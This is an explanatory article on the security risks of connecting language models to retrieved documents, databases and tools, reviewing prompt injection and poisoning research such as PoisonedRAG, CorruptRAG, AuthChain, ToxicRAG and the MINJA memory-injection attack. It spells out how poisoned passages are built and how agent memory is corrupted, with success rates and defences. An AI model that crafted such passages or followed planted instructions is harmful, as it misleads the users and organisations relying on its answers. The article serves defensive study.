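# Risks of connecting language models to databases and retrieved documents

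## How language models are connected to documents and databases

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. Training sets the model's parameters, and whatever the model can state about the world comes from these numbers. They hold nothing about what happened after training ended. The training text also didn't contain most of what an organization wants to ask about, such as its contracts or its customers' orders.

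Retraining a model every time a price changes would be slow and expensive, so developers usually connect it to outside text instead. When someone asks a question, software fetches material that looks relevant and places it in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). They treated a model's parameters as a memory that is hard to expand or revise and gives little insight into where an answer came from. They added a second memory made of ordinary text, which people can read and correct, and showed that replacing this text updates what the system can answer.

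Connecting a language model to documents or databases is useful because the model can base its answers on the text it retrieves. This also creates most of the risk, because anyone who can change that text can change the answers.

### From a question to a prompt

Take an online shop that connects a model to its help pages. A customer asks how long she has to return a coat.

Before she asked her question, software had cut the help pages into passages, because a whole handbook would take up too much of the prompt and make the one relevant line hard to find. Lewis and colleagues split every article in the December 2018 version of Wikipedia into separate 100-word chunks, which produced 21 million passages. The collection of passages, with an index for searching it, is called the document store.

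A second, smaller model called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When the customer's question arrives, an encoder turns that into an embedding too. The retriever, the component that scores passages against a question, compares the two lists. In the method of *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which the first RAG system took over, the score is a dot product:

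sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

Here q is the question, p is a passage, E_Q and E_P are the encoders, and the u's and v's are the entries of the two d-dimensional embeddings. If every embedding has length one, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, hence the common term "cosine similarity". The formula is deliberately crude. It compares the question and passage only after each has been encoded separately, so the system can compute all the passage embeddings in advance. A network that processed the question and passage together might estimate relevance better, but it would have to run again for every pair.

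Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. Two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question's embedding be (0.8, 0.6), and let the store hold three passages:

| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| B. "We pay refunds to the card that you used." | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 + 0.00 = 0.80 |
| C. "Our warehouse opens at seven on weekdays." | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.00 |

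The developer has set k = 2, so the retriever returns the top two passages, A and B, and C is left out of the prompt. The application assembles the prompt from the developer's instructions ("answer the customer from the passages below"), the two passages and the question. The model replies that she has 30 days.

Now suppose the store still holds a help page from three years ago, passage D, which gives the period as 14 days. Its wording matches her question more closely, with an embedding of (0.8, 0.6) and a score of 1.00. D replaces B in the top two, so the model receives conflicting return periods from D and A. D is a stale document, a genuine text that was once correct but no longer applies. A forged page that gives the period as 90 days could score just as high. It would be a poisoned passage, which an attacker places in a store to change the system's answers. The similarity formula doesn't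 measure truth, age or authorship, but a developer can record the provenance of each passage (where it came from, who wrote it and when) and make the system use it.

Retrieved text does not fully determine the answer. On one standard question set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, using its parameters or partial clues in the passages. A model may therefore sometimes override a retrieved passage, whether the passage is true or false.

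### From a question to a query

The shop's help pages are prose, but its orders are stored in tables. No passage states how many orders the shop took in 2023, so the number has to be counted. A relational database can do this when given a query in SQL, a language that most of the shop's staff cannot write. In text-to-SQL, a model translates their question into the query.

Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, give the usual definition. The system receives a question q and a schema S, which lists the tables and their columns, and it looks for the most probable query given both:

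Q̂ = argmax_Q Pr(Q | q, S)

Their worked example is a table named Orders, with columns for the order's number, customer, date, year and amount. Asked how many orders customers placed in 2023, the model has to map "how many" to a count and "in 2023" to a condition on the year column:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;`

The application sends this line to the database, which runs it and returns a number, say 4,180. The model may then put the number into a sentence.

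The model could write that query from the column names alone, without seeing any orders. But if the application passes the resulting rows back to the model for phrasing, any text in those rows enters the prompt, including whatever a customer once typed into the delivery notes box. Databases, like web pages, can therefore expose a model to text written by strangers.

Researchers mostly grade these systems by execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as a reference query. Dave and colleagues point out that this can be too lenient, since a wrong query may return the right result by coincidence. For example, if a shop opened in January 2023 and closed that December, a query that omits the year still returns the correct count for 2023. A larger problem for security is that execution accuracy doesn't measure whether the user is allowed to see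 the data. A query that lists every customer's home address can be graded as correct, and the database will run it for any user as long as the application's database account has permission to read that table.

Database administrators had ways to limit access to data long before language models. One is least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. Another is row-level security, which uses database rules to limit which rows each user or role can read or change. Both work outside the model, so they don't depend on the model behaving correctly.

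### Agents that write and call tools

In the systems described so far, a fixed program decides when to search and what to do with the result. An agent is a model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running queries or sending messages. The application gives the model a list of tools and their descriptions. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The application then runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. This cycle often repeats many times.

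When a customer writes to the shop that her coat never came, an agent might look up the order, check the courier's record, mark the order as refunded and email her. The last two steps change something. In SQL terms, the agent can now issue UPDATE and DELETE as well as SELECT. A mistake can then do more harm than misleading one reader, who may notice, because it can alter the record that everyone consults afterwards.

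Each connection between a model and a tool used to need its own code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces that with a common standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers expose data through MCP servers and build applications, called clients, that connect to them. A sample request in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) contains the method (a tool call), the tool (search), the argument ("otters") and some details of the client. Anthropic has since donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. MCP is very widely used, with close to half a billion downloads of its main development kits a month, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky.

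An MCP server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a client can use the label to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. But the label is only a hint, because a server can mark a tool read-only and still delete files, as the project's own blog acknowledges (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The blog advises developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment.

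The same post attributes much of the danger to combinations of tools. It uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for a session in which an agent can read private data, takes in content from untrusted sources and can send information out. Whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what other tools the agent has. Users routinely mix tools from several servers, so a server's author cannot know whether its tools will be safe.

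### Commands and data in one sequence

Document search, generated SQL and agents share a weakness. The model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question, retrieved passages and tool results as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Developers put markers around the parts to distinguish them, but nothing in an ordinary model enforces those markers, so a sentence inside a retrieved passage can act on the model as a command.

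Web developers once had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. In a carelessly built site, a visitor could type a fragment of SQL into a form and the database would execute it. Parameterized queries prevent this. The programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's input separately, so the database treats the input as a value whatever it contains.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the cure for SQL injection. In his example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him for interview, which the model follows. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions placed in content it reads as if its user had given them. In security, a "confused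 deputy" is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on his behalf, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and he recommends that designers limit what a system can do once someone has fooled it.

Developers train models to rank their own instructions above anything in a retrieved document, and this training influences which instructions a model tends to follow. But *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes this ranking as a training objective and "not an architectural guarantee", and measurements support that description. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score for how well a model distinguishes instructions from data. None of the models tested scored high, and careful prompting and further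 training either helped little or made the models less useful. The problem persists in newer models. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that they still infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, even when the marker around it indicates a different speaker.

Another approach changes the model itself. An ordinary model gives a token the same input representation whether it belongs to a command or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the representations of data tokens so that they differ from those of commands from the first layer onward, and reports better separation scores even without dedicated safety training. This is progress, but it does not guarantee separation for every input, as a parameterized query does.

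### Six ways to fail

Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from retrieved text could still give the wrong return period for the coat. A page with the wrong return period contains no command for the model to ignore, and the model does what the developer asked when it repeats the number. Hidden instructions are therefore only one of the failures to guard against.

| Failure | What happens | Does it take an attacker? |
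|---|---|---|
| False content | The model repeats a claim from a poisoned passage or an unreliable source | Usually |
| Expired content | The retriever returns a stale document and the model answers from it | No |
| Hidden instructions | The model follows a command that someone placed in retrieved text | Yes |
| Unauthorized reading | The system reveals records that the person asking has no right to see | Not always |
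| Unwanted writing | An agent or a generated query changes or deletes live data | Not always |
| Compromise of the store itself | An intruder reaches the database directly and copies or alters what it holds | Yes |

Research covers these rows unevenly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 135 studies and sorted the attacks by whether they damage the integrity of the answers, the availability of the service or the confidentiality of the stored records. Of the 64 studies that mainly present attacks, 42 describe attacks that start by corrupting the store before retrieval, but only four of the 56 that mainly present defences protect the system at that stage. The survey also covers only security, so it leaves out harm that involves no attacker, such as when a customer relies on a price from an expired list.

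Where there is an attacker, researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = attempts in which the system gives the answer or takes the action the attacker wanted ÷ all attempts

If a forger wants the shop's assistant to promise 90 days, and it does so in 60 of 200 test conversations, the attack success rate (ASR) is 30%. A system that refuses every question has an ASR of zero but is useless, so a fair test also reports how well the system answers when nobody is attacking it. What the attacker had to know and how much they could plant also matter. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking the headline rates of different papers because the studies assume different targets, access and budgets. An ASR of 90% for an attacker who knew the exact question beforehand and could write to the store at will may indicate a smaller danger than 20% for one who had neither advantage.

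## False passages planted in a document store: the PoisonedRAG experiments

In the shop's document store, a forged help page that promises a 90-day return period could outscore the genuine one, but the model might not repeat the false claim. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured whether models repeat such claims and how many forged pages an attacker needs. They released a first version in 2024 and presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Researchers who have since designed other attacks of this kind compare their results with it.

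### Two conditions for a poisoned passage

The attacker in these experiments chooses a question and a wrong answer to it. In the paper's example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the wrong answer is Tim Cook of Apple. The attacker can only add a few texts to the store, and can't read the store, change the model or send the model a question.

Let D be the clean store, Γ the set of planted passages, q the question and R the answer that the attacker wants. The retriever selects E(q; D ∪ Γ), the k best-scoring passages in the combined store. The attack succeeds when

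LLM(q, E(q; D ∪ Γ)) = R

Zou and colleagues want this equation to hold for as many chosen questions as possible, and their ASR is the share of those questions for which it holds. An outsider who can't see the store or the model can't solve for Γ directly, but the equation implies two conditions on any planted passage P.

The retrieval condition comes from E. P has no effect unless it is among the top k passages, so a single planted passage has to outscore the k-th best clean one. In the shop's store, k was 2 and the clean passages scored 0.96, 0.80 and 0.00, so a planted passage is retrieved if it scores above 0.80. An attacker who wants to fill both places needs two planted passages that each score above 0.96.

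The generation condition, which comes from the equals sign, is that P must lead the model to answer R once P is in the prompt. The attacker doesn't know which passages will accompany P, so Zou and colleagues simplify the condition and require that the model answer R when given P alone. This is an approximation, since a passage that produces R on its own may not do so when a genuine passage appears beside it.

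The conditions can conflict. A passage that just repeats the question would score very well and answer nothing, while a well-written falsehood might rank too low for the model ever to see it. Zou and colleagues get around this by joining two pieces of text:

P = S + I

The text I carries the false information, and S helps the retriever find the planted text. The attacker asks a language model to write I, a passage of about 30 words, then checks that a model given only this passage returns the wrong answer. If it doesn't, the attacker asks for another draft. On average, one to three drafts were enough.

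How the attacker chooses S depends on what they know about the retriever. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about it and uses the question itself as S, on the reasoning that no other text would resemble the question more closely. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which anyone can get if the developer uses a publicly released retriever, and can compute which changes to the wording of S raise the similarity score.

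### Five passages among millions

Zou and colleagues ran the attack on three standard question sets, each with its own store. The stores for Natural Questions and HotpotQA consist of Wikipedia text, and the one for MS-MARCO consists of web pages collected through Microsoft's Bing. From each set they drew 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They planted five passages per question and set k to 5. Without an attack, their default system, Google's PaLM 2 with a retriever called Contriever, answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

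The table gives black-box attack success rates. The columns for S alone, I alone and both together come from the default system. The last column gives the range across eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna.

| Question set | Clean passages in store | S alone | I alone | S + I | S + I, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 3% | 69% | 97% | 88–97% |
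| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 6% | 100% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 2% | 57% | 91% | 89–96% |

The columns for S alone and I alone support the derivation. Passages made of S alone almost always reached the prompt but almost never changed the answer. On Natural Questions, passages made of I alone took only about half of the five places. They took more on HotpotQA, probably because its long questions name so many people and works that any false claim about them already closely matches the question.

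The researchers counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, which could overstate the success rate. When they read the Natural Questions replies from five of the models themselves, they found similar black-box success rates, from 86% to 98%. The white-box version was little better than the black-box version and sometimes worse, so keeping the choice of retriever secret gives a developer almost no protection.

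As a proportion of the store, the planted text is tiny. For one target question in the Natural Questions store it is

5 ÷ (2,681,468 + 5) ≈ 0.0000019

or about one passage in 536,000. Zou and colleagues also tried the December 2018 Wikipedia, the same snapshot that Lewis and colleagues had cut into 21 million passages. There the planted share falls to one in 4.2 million, yet the black-box ASR was 95%, 100% and 94% for the three sets of questions.

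A larger store gives little protection because the planted passages compete only with the few clean passages that rank near the top for a question. A passage about the boiling point of mercury scores close to zero for a question about OpenAI, so adding a million more like it would not change the top results. On Natural Questions, the planted passages filled 96% of the places in the prompt.

The damage is also hard to notice, because a developer who checks the system's general accuracy after such an attack would see the usual score. In the black-box version, planted passages were retrieved for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't chosen, and they changed none of the answers.

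### The defences Zou and colleagues tried

Because S copies the question, one defense is to reword the question before searching. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each question five ways, and the ASR fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. A paraphrase has nearly the same embedding as the original, so the search still returns the planted passages. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess a user's exact words.

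PoisonedRAG also tested filtering by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Garbled text has high perplexity, but the planted passages read normally because each consisted of an ordinary question and false text written by a language model. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the planted passages also removed a large share of the clean ones. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because the five passages planted for each question all differed.

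Retrieving more passages was a more effective defense. With k = 50 and five planted passages, at least 45 of the 50 retrieved must be clean. This lowered the ASR on HotpotQA to 41%, which is an improvement but still high. Longer prompts also take more computation, and an attacker who can plant five passages may be able to plant 20.

### Can one passage do it?

In the main experiment, the attacker plants five passages and the retriever returns five, so the planted passages can fill the whole context and leave the model nothing correct to compare them with. An attack success rate of 97% under these conditions shows that an attacker can control what the retriever returns, but it is much weaker evidence of what a model does when true and false passages disagree.

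The 2024 version of *PoisonedRAG* has an appendix that bears on this. In it, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five passages in the prompt were planted (black-box version, default model):

| Planted passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

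The objection is partly right. The attack's success depends a good deal on how many of the retrieved passages are false, but one false passage among four clean ones still succeeds about half the time. In a failed attack described in the appendix, GPT-4 was asked who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?" It received a planted passage that credited John Newton and a clean one that credited William Chatterton Dix, and it answered Dix.

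Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend this objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, arguing that planting enough passages to outnumber the correct ones takes a lot of resources and makes detection likelier. They also examined the top five passages retrieved for 50 Natural Questions queries with no attack under way, and for most queries fewer than three passages were really relevant. I think this finding counts against the objection. If one of the five passages is forged, the four clean ones often include only one or two that contain the right answer, so the forged passage has less competition than their number suggests.

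Zhang and colleagues then limited the attacker to one passage per question. PoisonedRAG's black-box version had success rates of 52% to 83% across three question sets and four GPT models, while their own attack, CorruptRAG, reached 84% to 98%. CorruptRAG keeps the two-part construction but changes the false half, which now describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the wrong answer as the latest information. The other passages in the prompt then seem to confirm the planted one, because they contain the answer it described as outdated. One variant uses a fixed template, and another uses a language model to rewrite the template as ordinary prose.

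Zhang and colleagues ran two defences against prompt injection to test whether CorruptRAG's passages are disguised instructions. The first, which has a language model look for malicious passages, caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages. It also flagged 20% of clean material, so it was worse than guessing at detecting CorruptRAG. The second, a warning in the model's prompt, cut the success rate of planted instructions from 78% to 63%, but CorruptRAG's template variant still succeeded 94% of the time. Giving the model extra correct passages cut the success rate of single-passage PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions, but that of CorruptRAG only from 97% to 80%.

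Honest corrections are worded the same way, which makes defense difficult. When the shop changes its return period, it will probably mention the old period on the new page and say that it no longer applies. A model that ignored such notices would be useless for any information that changes.

Two other groups have built similar single-passage attacks. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, which targets questions that link several facts. Its passage covers every element of the question, whereas genuine evidence is usually spread across several passages, and adds an institution's endorsement and a recent date. On the full stores, Chang and colleagues report average success rates over six models of 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. AuthChain's text also reads more naturally than PoisonedRAG's, with an average perplexity of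 33.4 against 69.9.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, had a language model write a small story around the false answer. The passage gives the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it and lists authorities who supposedly agree with the new one. Its ASR ranged from 61% to 91%. More usefully, Lu and colleagues reran the earlier attacks with one passage each, on four small open models:

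| Attack, one passage per question | Earlier result | In Lu and colleagues' rerun |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52–83% (Zhang and colleagues) | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 84–98% | 28–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85–97% | 55–77% |
| AuthChain | 78–87% (averages) | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | none | 61–91% |

CorruptRAG's template shows a very large drop for an attack with the same budget. Lu and colleagues used different models, a different retriever and a different measure of success, which doesn't count an attack if the model already gave the wrong answer before any passage was planted. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. The researchers also acknowledge that each figure in their comparison comes from a single run and that the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions.

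ToxicRAG's headline range should also be discounted heavily, because the stores it was tested on were unrealistically small. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages and added 100 poisoned ones, one per target question, so nearly half the store was poisoned. By comparison, Zou and colleagues' 500 poisoned passages for their 100 Natural Questions targets would together make up only about one in 5,400 passages in their store. The MS-MARCO store, with 9,139 clean passages, was the closest to a realistic size and had the lowest ASR, 61% to 63%. A planted passage reached the top five for only 66% of those questions, so most of the failures happened because no planted passage was retrieved. A separate test with up to 100,000 clean passages suggests that store size affects ToxicRAG's success less than it affects CorruptRAG's template, but again there was only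 one run per size.

I would trust the finding that a single planted passage can work more than any of the reported percentages. Three groups found this independently, two of them on full-sized document stores. None tested a leading model of 2026. The strongest models tested were GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model from March 2025, and newer ones may weigh conflicting sources better. How the rest of the system handles the retrieved passages also affects the success rate.

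### Who can write to a store

All of these researchers placed their passages in the store themselves, on their own machines. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether any real deployment would give an attacker that access. For many stores, how much the results matter depends on the answer.

A store built from a public wiki is especially exposed to planted passages. Zou and colleagues cite what they describe as a conservative estimate, by Carlini and colleagues, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Volunteers revert vandalism, often quickly, but a developer who copies the wiki also copies any vandalism present at the time, and later corrections to the live page don't reach the store until someone rebuilds it. If a store takes in web pages, an attacker can publish a page without having to edit anyone else's text.

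A company's private store is usually safer from strangers, and Zou and colleagues mention insiders as the threat here. If the online shop indexes its shared drive, each of the 40 employees who can edit files there can change what the assistant tells customers, and so can anyone who takes over one of their accounts. The shop gave the employees that permission so that they could work together, without considering what customers would be told. Outsiders' text also gets in if staff save suppliers' brochures or customers' letters to the drive, and an employee saving a brochure has no reason to suspect an attack.

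A developer can defend against planted passages by indexing only the folders whose authors are entitled to set policy, requiring a second person to approve changes, and recording where each passage came from so that someone can trace and remove a bad one. These measures don't require the model to recognize false passages, but they work only when somebody controls what enters the store.

### Agents that fill their own memory

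Some agents have a store that no person maintains. They save a record of each completed task, and when a new request arrives, they retrieve the most similar records to use as examples. Retrieval works as it does for the help pages, but the passages come from ordinary conversations.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) showed that a user can exploit this without access to the memory itself. The attack, MINJA, aims to make the agent confuse one thing with another. In the medical example, a later user asks for patient A's prescription and the agent fetches patient B's.

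The attacker begins with a normal request about patient A and appends a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B. The agent accepts the explanation, and its reasoning, including the false link, is saved to memory. The attacker then repeats the request with less and less of the explanation, but the earlier records lead the agent to reproduce the link anyway. Memory eventually holds records in which an innocent-looking question about A is followed by reasoning about B. These records satisfy both conditions from the start of the section, because the question resembles what a real user will ask and the reasoning gives the model a precedent to follow.

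Dong and colleagues tested three kinds of agent built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o: one shopped in a simulated web store, one queried hospital records and one answered exam questions. On average, 98.2% of attempts to get a malicious record into memory succeeded, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 76.8%. These figures depend on the assumption that all users share one memory, which Dong and colleagues say is common in existing agent frameworks. In their setup, a user's feedback also helps decide whether the agent keeps a record, so an attacker can approve his own.

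A January 2026 study casts doubt on how far these rates apply to real use. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues attacked agents for electronic health records, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B with real clinical data. They attribute MINJA's rates to "idealized conditions" and found that the attack was much less effective when the memory already held legitimate records.

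Clean records gave the hospital agent some protection, whereas millions of clean passages gave none in PoisonedRAG, probably because of what the clean records are about. Wikipedia contains few passages that resemble any one question. A hospital agent's memory consists of requests that look much alike, so many genuine records score nearly as well as the planted ones and take some of the top k places. If that is right, an agent is most exposed when its memory is nearly empty or when a request resembles few of those it has stored.

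Sunil and colleagues also propose defences, one of which scores records for trust and gives older ones less weight. The lower weighting limits how long a successful attack lasts, but does not protect against newly planted records.

Giving each user a separate memory removes MINJA's main assumption, although Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still hijack an account. It also doesn't stop an agent from saving malicious content that it reads on a web page or receives from another agent. *MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten agents, found that these routes corrupted memory more often than users' own messages did. Agents that saved text in intact chunks were the most vulnerable. Those that broke it down into separate facts were less vulnerable, because doing so diluted the malicious content as it was saved.

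Some of the evidence for the web-page route is weak. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes an earlier attack of this type because the agent had to store the same malicious text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. But developers have an incentive to make agents save and retrieve more, because this makes them better at long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that it also gives attackers more openings, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

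## One planted passage against four system designs

Apart from the attacks on agent memory, the attacks described so far targeted simple systems that search once and have a model answer from the results. Developers also build more elaborate systems, some of them specifically to handle sources that disagree. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared four designs when a single passage in the store is false. The paper is a preprint by one independent author, who paid for the computing himself.

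Korn used the Natural Questions set and a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, as Zou and colleagues had done. He kept only questions for which the top ten search results from the clean store included a passage with the right answer, because otherwise a wrong reply might just reflect a failed search. He also dropped 229 questions for which the attacker's answer was arguably also right, leaving 921.

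Each system answered these questions three times: once from the clean store, once with an ordinary false passage added, and once with a passage that describes the right answer as outdated, made using Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG method. Both false passages support the same wrong answer. All four systems used GPT-5-mini, so any differences between them come from their designs, not the model.

### Four ways to handle a contradiction

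Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves ten passages about returns, and one of them is a forged page that gives the period as 90 days.

Plain RAG puts all ten passages into one prompt and calls the model once. No separate step compares them, so the answer depends on how the model weighs them.

The agent has one tool that searches and returns ten passages, and another that opens a single document. It can search again in different words and stops when it has enough evidence. Another search may find additional genuine pages that contradict the forged one. Korn calls this an implicit form of majority voting.

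The debate design, MADAM-RAG, comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). It gives each passage to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that passage alone. The copies then see one another's answers and can revise their own over several rounds. Finally, another call to the model, the aggregator, turns the exchange into one reply.

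The recursive design keeps the retrieved text outside the prompt. The model writes short programs that search and compare the text, and calls itself on the parts that look useful. For each question, Korn fetched the top 100 passages and gave the system every passage from the Wikipedia articles they came from, typically about 2,600 passages.

| Design | Correct, clean store | ASR, ordinary false passage | ASR, CorruptRAG passage | Median time per question |
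|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 6.4 s |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 11.0 s |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 336.9 s |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 79.5 s |

Both attack success rates cover only questions that the design answered correctly from the clean store:

ASR = questions answered correctly when clean and lost under attack ÷ questions answered correctly when clean

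Without this restriction, the rate would also include failures that the false passage didn't cause. The restriction makes little difference for three of the designs (for plain RAG, the rate over all 921 questions is 83.0%). But the debate system failed on over 40% of the questions with no attack, and its rate over all questions is 51.9%. The restriction also means that the designs are compared on different questions. Plain RAG's rate is based on about 847 questions and the debate system's on about 521, which are probably the easier ones.

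The rates for the ordinary passage also exclude questions for which it was not retrieved. Without a copy of the question to help it rank, the passage reached the top ten only about 61.5% of the time. When it did, the attack still succeeded against plain RAG on half the questions, even though the passage was one of ten and did not claim that the others were out of date.

### Fooled, or undecided?

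The debate system's 45.5% is close to the agent's 43.8%, but the two systems fail in different ways. Korn counts an attack as successful if the reply contains the attacker's answer and doesn't give the right one. He says this captures only cases in which the system was really fooled, but his breakdown of the replies doesn't support that. Under the CorruptRAG attack, the debate system stated a wrong answer on only 14 of the 921 questions, yet 478 attacks against it were counted as successful. Nearly all of these must be replies that gave both the right and wrong answers.

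Adding up Korn's categories for the CorruptRAG attack, over all 921 questions, gives a clearer picture:

| Design | Right answer | Several answers, no choice | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 16.5% | 10.9% | 72.6% | 0.1% |
| Agent | 51.5% | 18.2% | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| Debate | 26.8% | 52.2% | 1.5% | 19.4% |
| Recursive | 69.1% | 1.5% | 29.2% | 0.2% |

The agent and the recursive system stated wrong answers equally often. The attack had a lower success rate against the recursive system because that system rarely left a question open and was correct more often when it chose an answer. The effect of an undecided reply depends on who or what receives it. A customer who reads "30 days or 90 days" can call the shop to check, but a program may copy the first number into a refund form.

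In one of Korn's examples, the question is which player has won the most Gold Glove awards at shortstop. The right answer is Ozzie Smith, and the planted one is Omar Vizquel. Plain RAG answered Vizquel and repeated the planted passage's line about the latest data. The agent answered Smith and pointed out that one document wrongly put Vizquel first. The recursive system gave Smith's name and his 13 awards without comment. The debate system listed both men as correct.

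It often did this on the clean store too, where 29.6% of its replies gave several answers and 11.7% gave none (41.4% in total, after rounding). This is probably largely because Wang and colleagues built MADAM-RAG for questions that can have more than one right answer, such as the year Michael Jordan was born (1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for the professor). They gave each passage its own copy of the model so that the majority would not override an answer found in only one passage. This also protects an answer found only in a forged passage. In another of Korn's examples, seven copies had the right answer and one had the planted answer, and the aggregator still presented both.

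Korn's version also departs from the published description. The copies read one another's raw answers between rounds, as in the code that Wang and colleagues released, whereas their paper describes a summary. Wang and colleagues also used different models, and reported a clear gain. On a test with conflicting documents and one right answer per question, debate raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy to 43.1%, from 27.3% when all the documents were put into one prompt. The 41.4% is therefore a result for one reimplementation on questions with single answers, not for debate in general.

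### Wording and ranking

The CorruptRAG passage has an advantage over the ordinary one in both ranking and wording, and Korn estimated how much each contributes. He first took the questions for which both false passages had reached the system and compared the success rates there, where ranking can't explain a difference. He then attributed the rest of the overall gap to retrieval. For plain RAG the overall rates are 83.0% and 32.8%, so

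83.0 − 32.8 = 50.2 = 32.2 (wording) + 18.0 (retrieval)

| Design | Gap, in points | Wording | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 50.2 | 32.2 | 18.0 |
| Agent | 34.5 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| Recursive | 8.4 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Debate | 17.7 | −1.8 | 19.5 |

In three of the four designs, persuasive wording mattered more than retrieval tuning. A developer who only stopped planted passages from ranking unusually high would leave most of CorruptRAG's advantage in place. The recursive system would gain almost nothing from this defense, because its 2,600 passages already included the ordinary false passage about 94.5% of the time.

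The wording made no measurable difference for the debate system. Korn suggests that the debate strips out the passage's rhetoric, because the aggregator reads only the copies' answers and never the passage. None of the debate system's 14 wrong replies repeated phrases such as "latest data", but that is a very small sample. The agent's wrong replies repeated such phrases 63% of the time, against 34% for plain RAG, and Korn takes this as a sign that repeated searching can amplify the framing. A simpler explanation is that the agent narrates its searches, so its replies have more room for borrowed phrases.

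Some of the difference attributed to wording may also come from length or layout. The ordinary passages were 80 to 120 words long, while the CorruptRAG text was limited to 30 words after the copied question. Korn says only that he measured an association.

### Why the rates could be higher or lower elsewhere

The experiment can't separate two possible causes of the recursive system's 24.4%. The system may reason better about contradictions, or the false passage may have less influence among 2,600 others than among ten. Giving plain RAG the same text would distinguish between them, but about 90% of these collections were too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once. The recursive system also cost about six cents a question by Korn's rough estimate, more than a hundred times as much as plain RAG.

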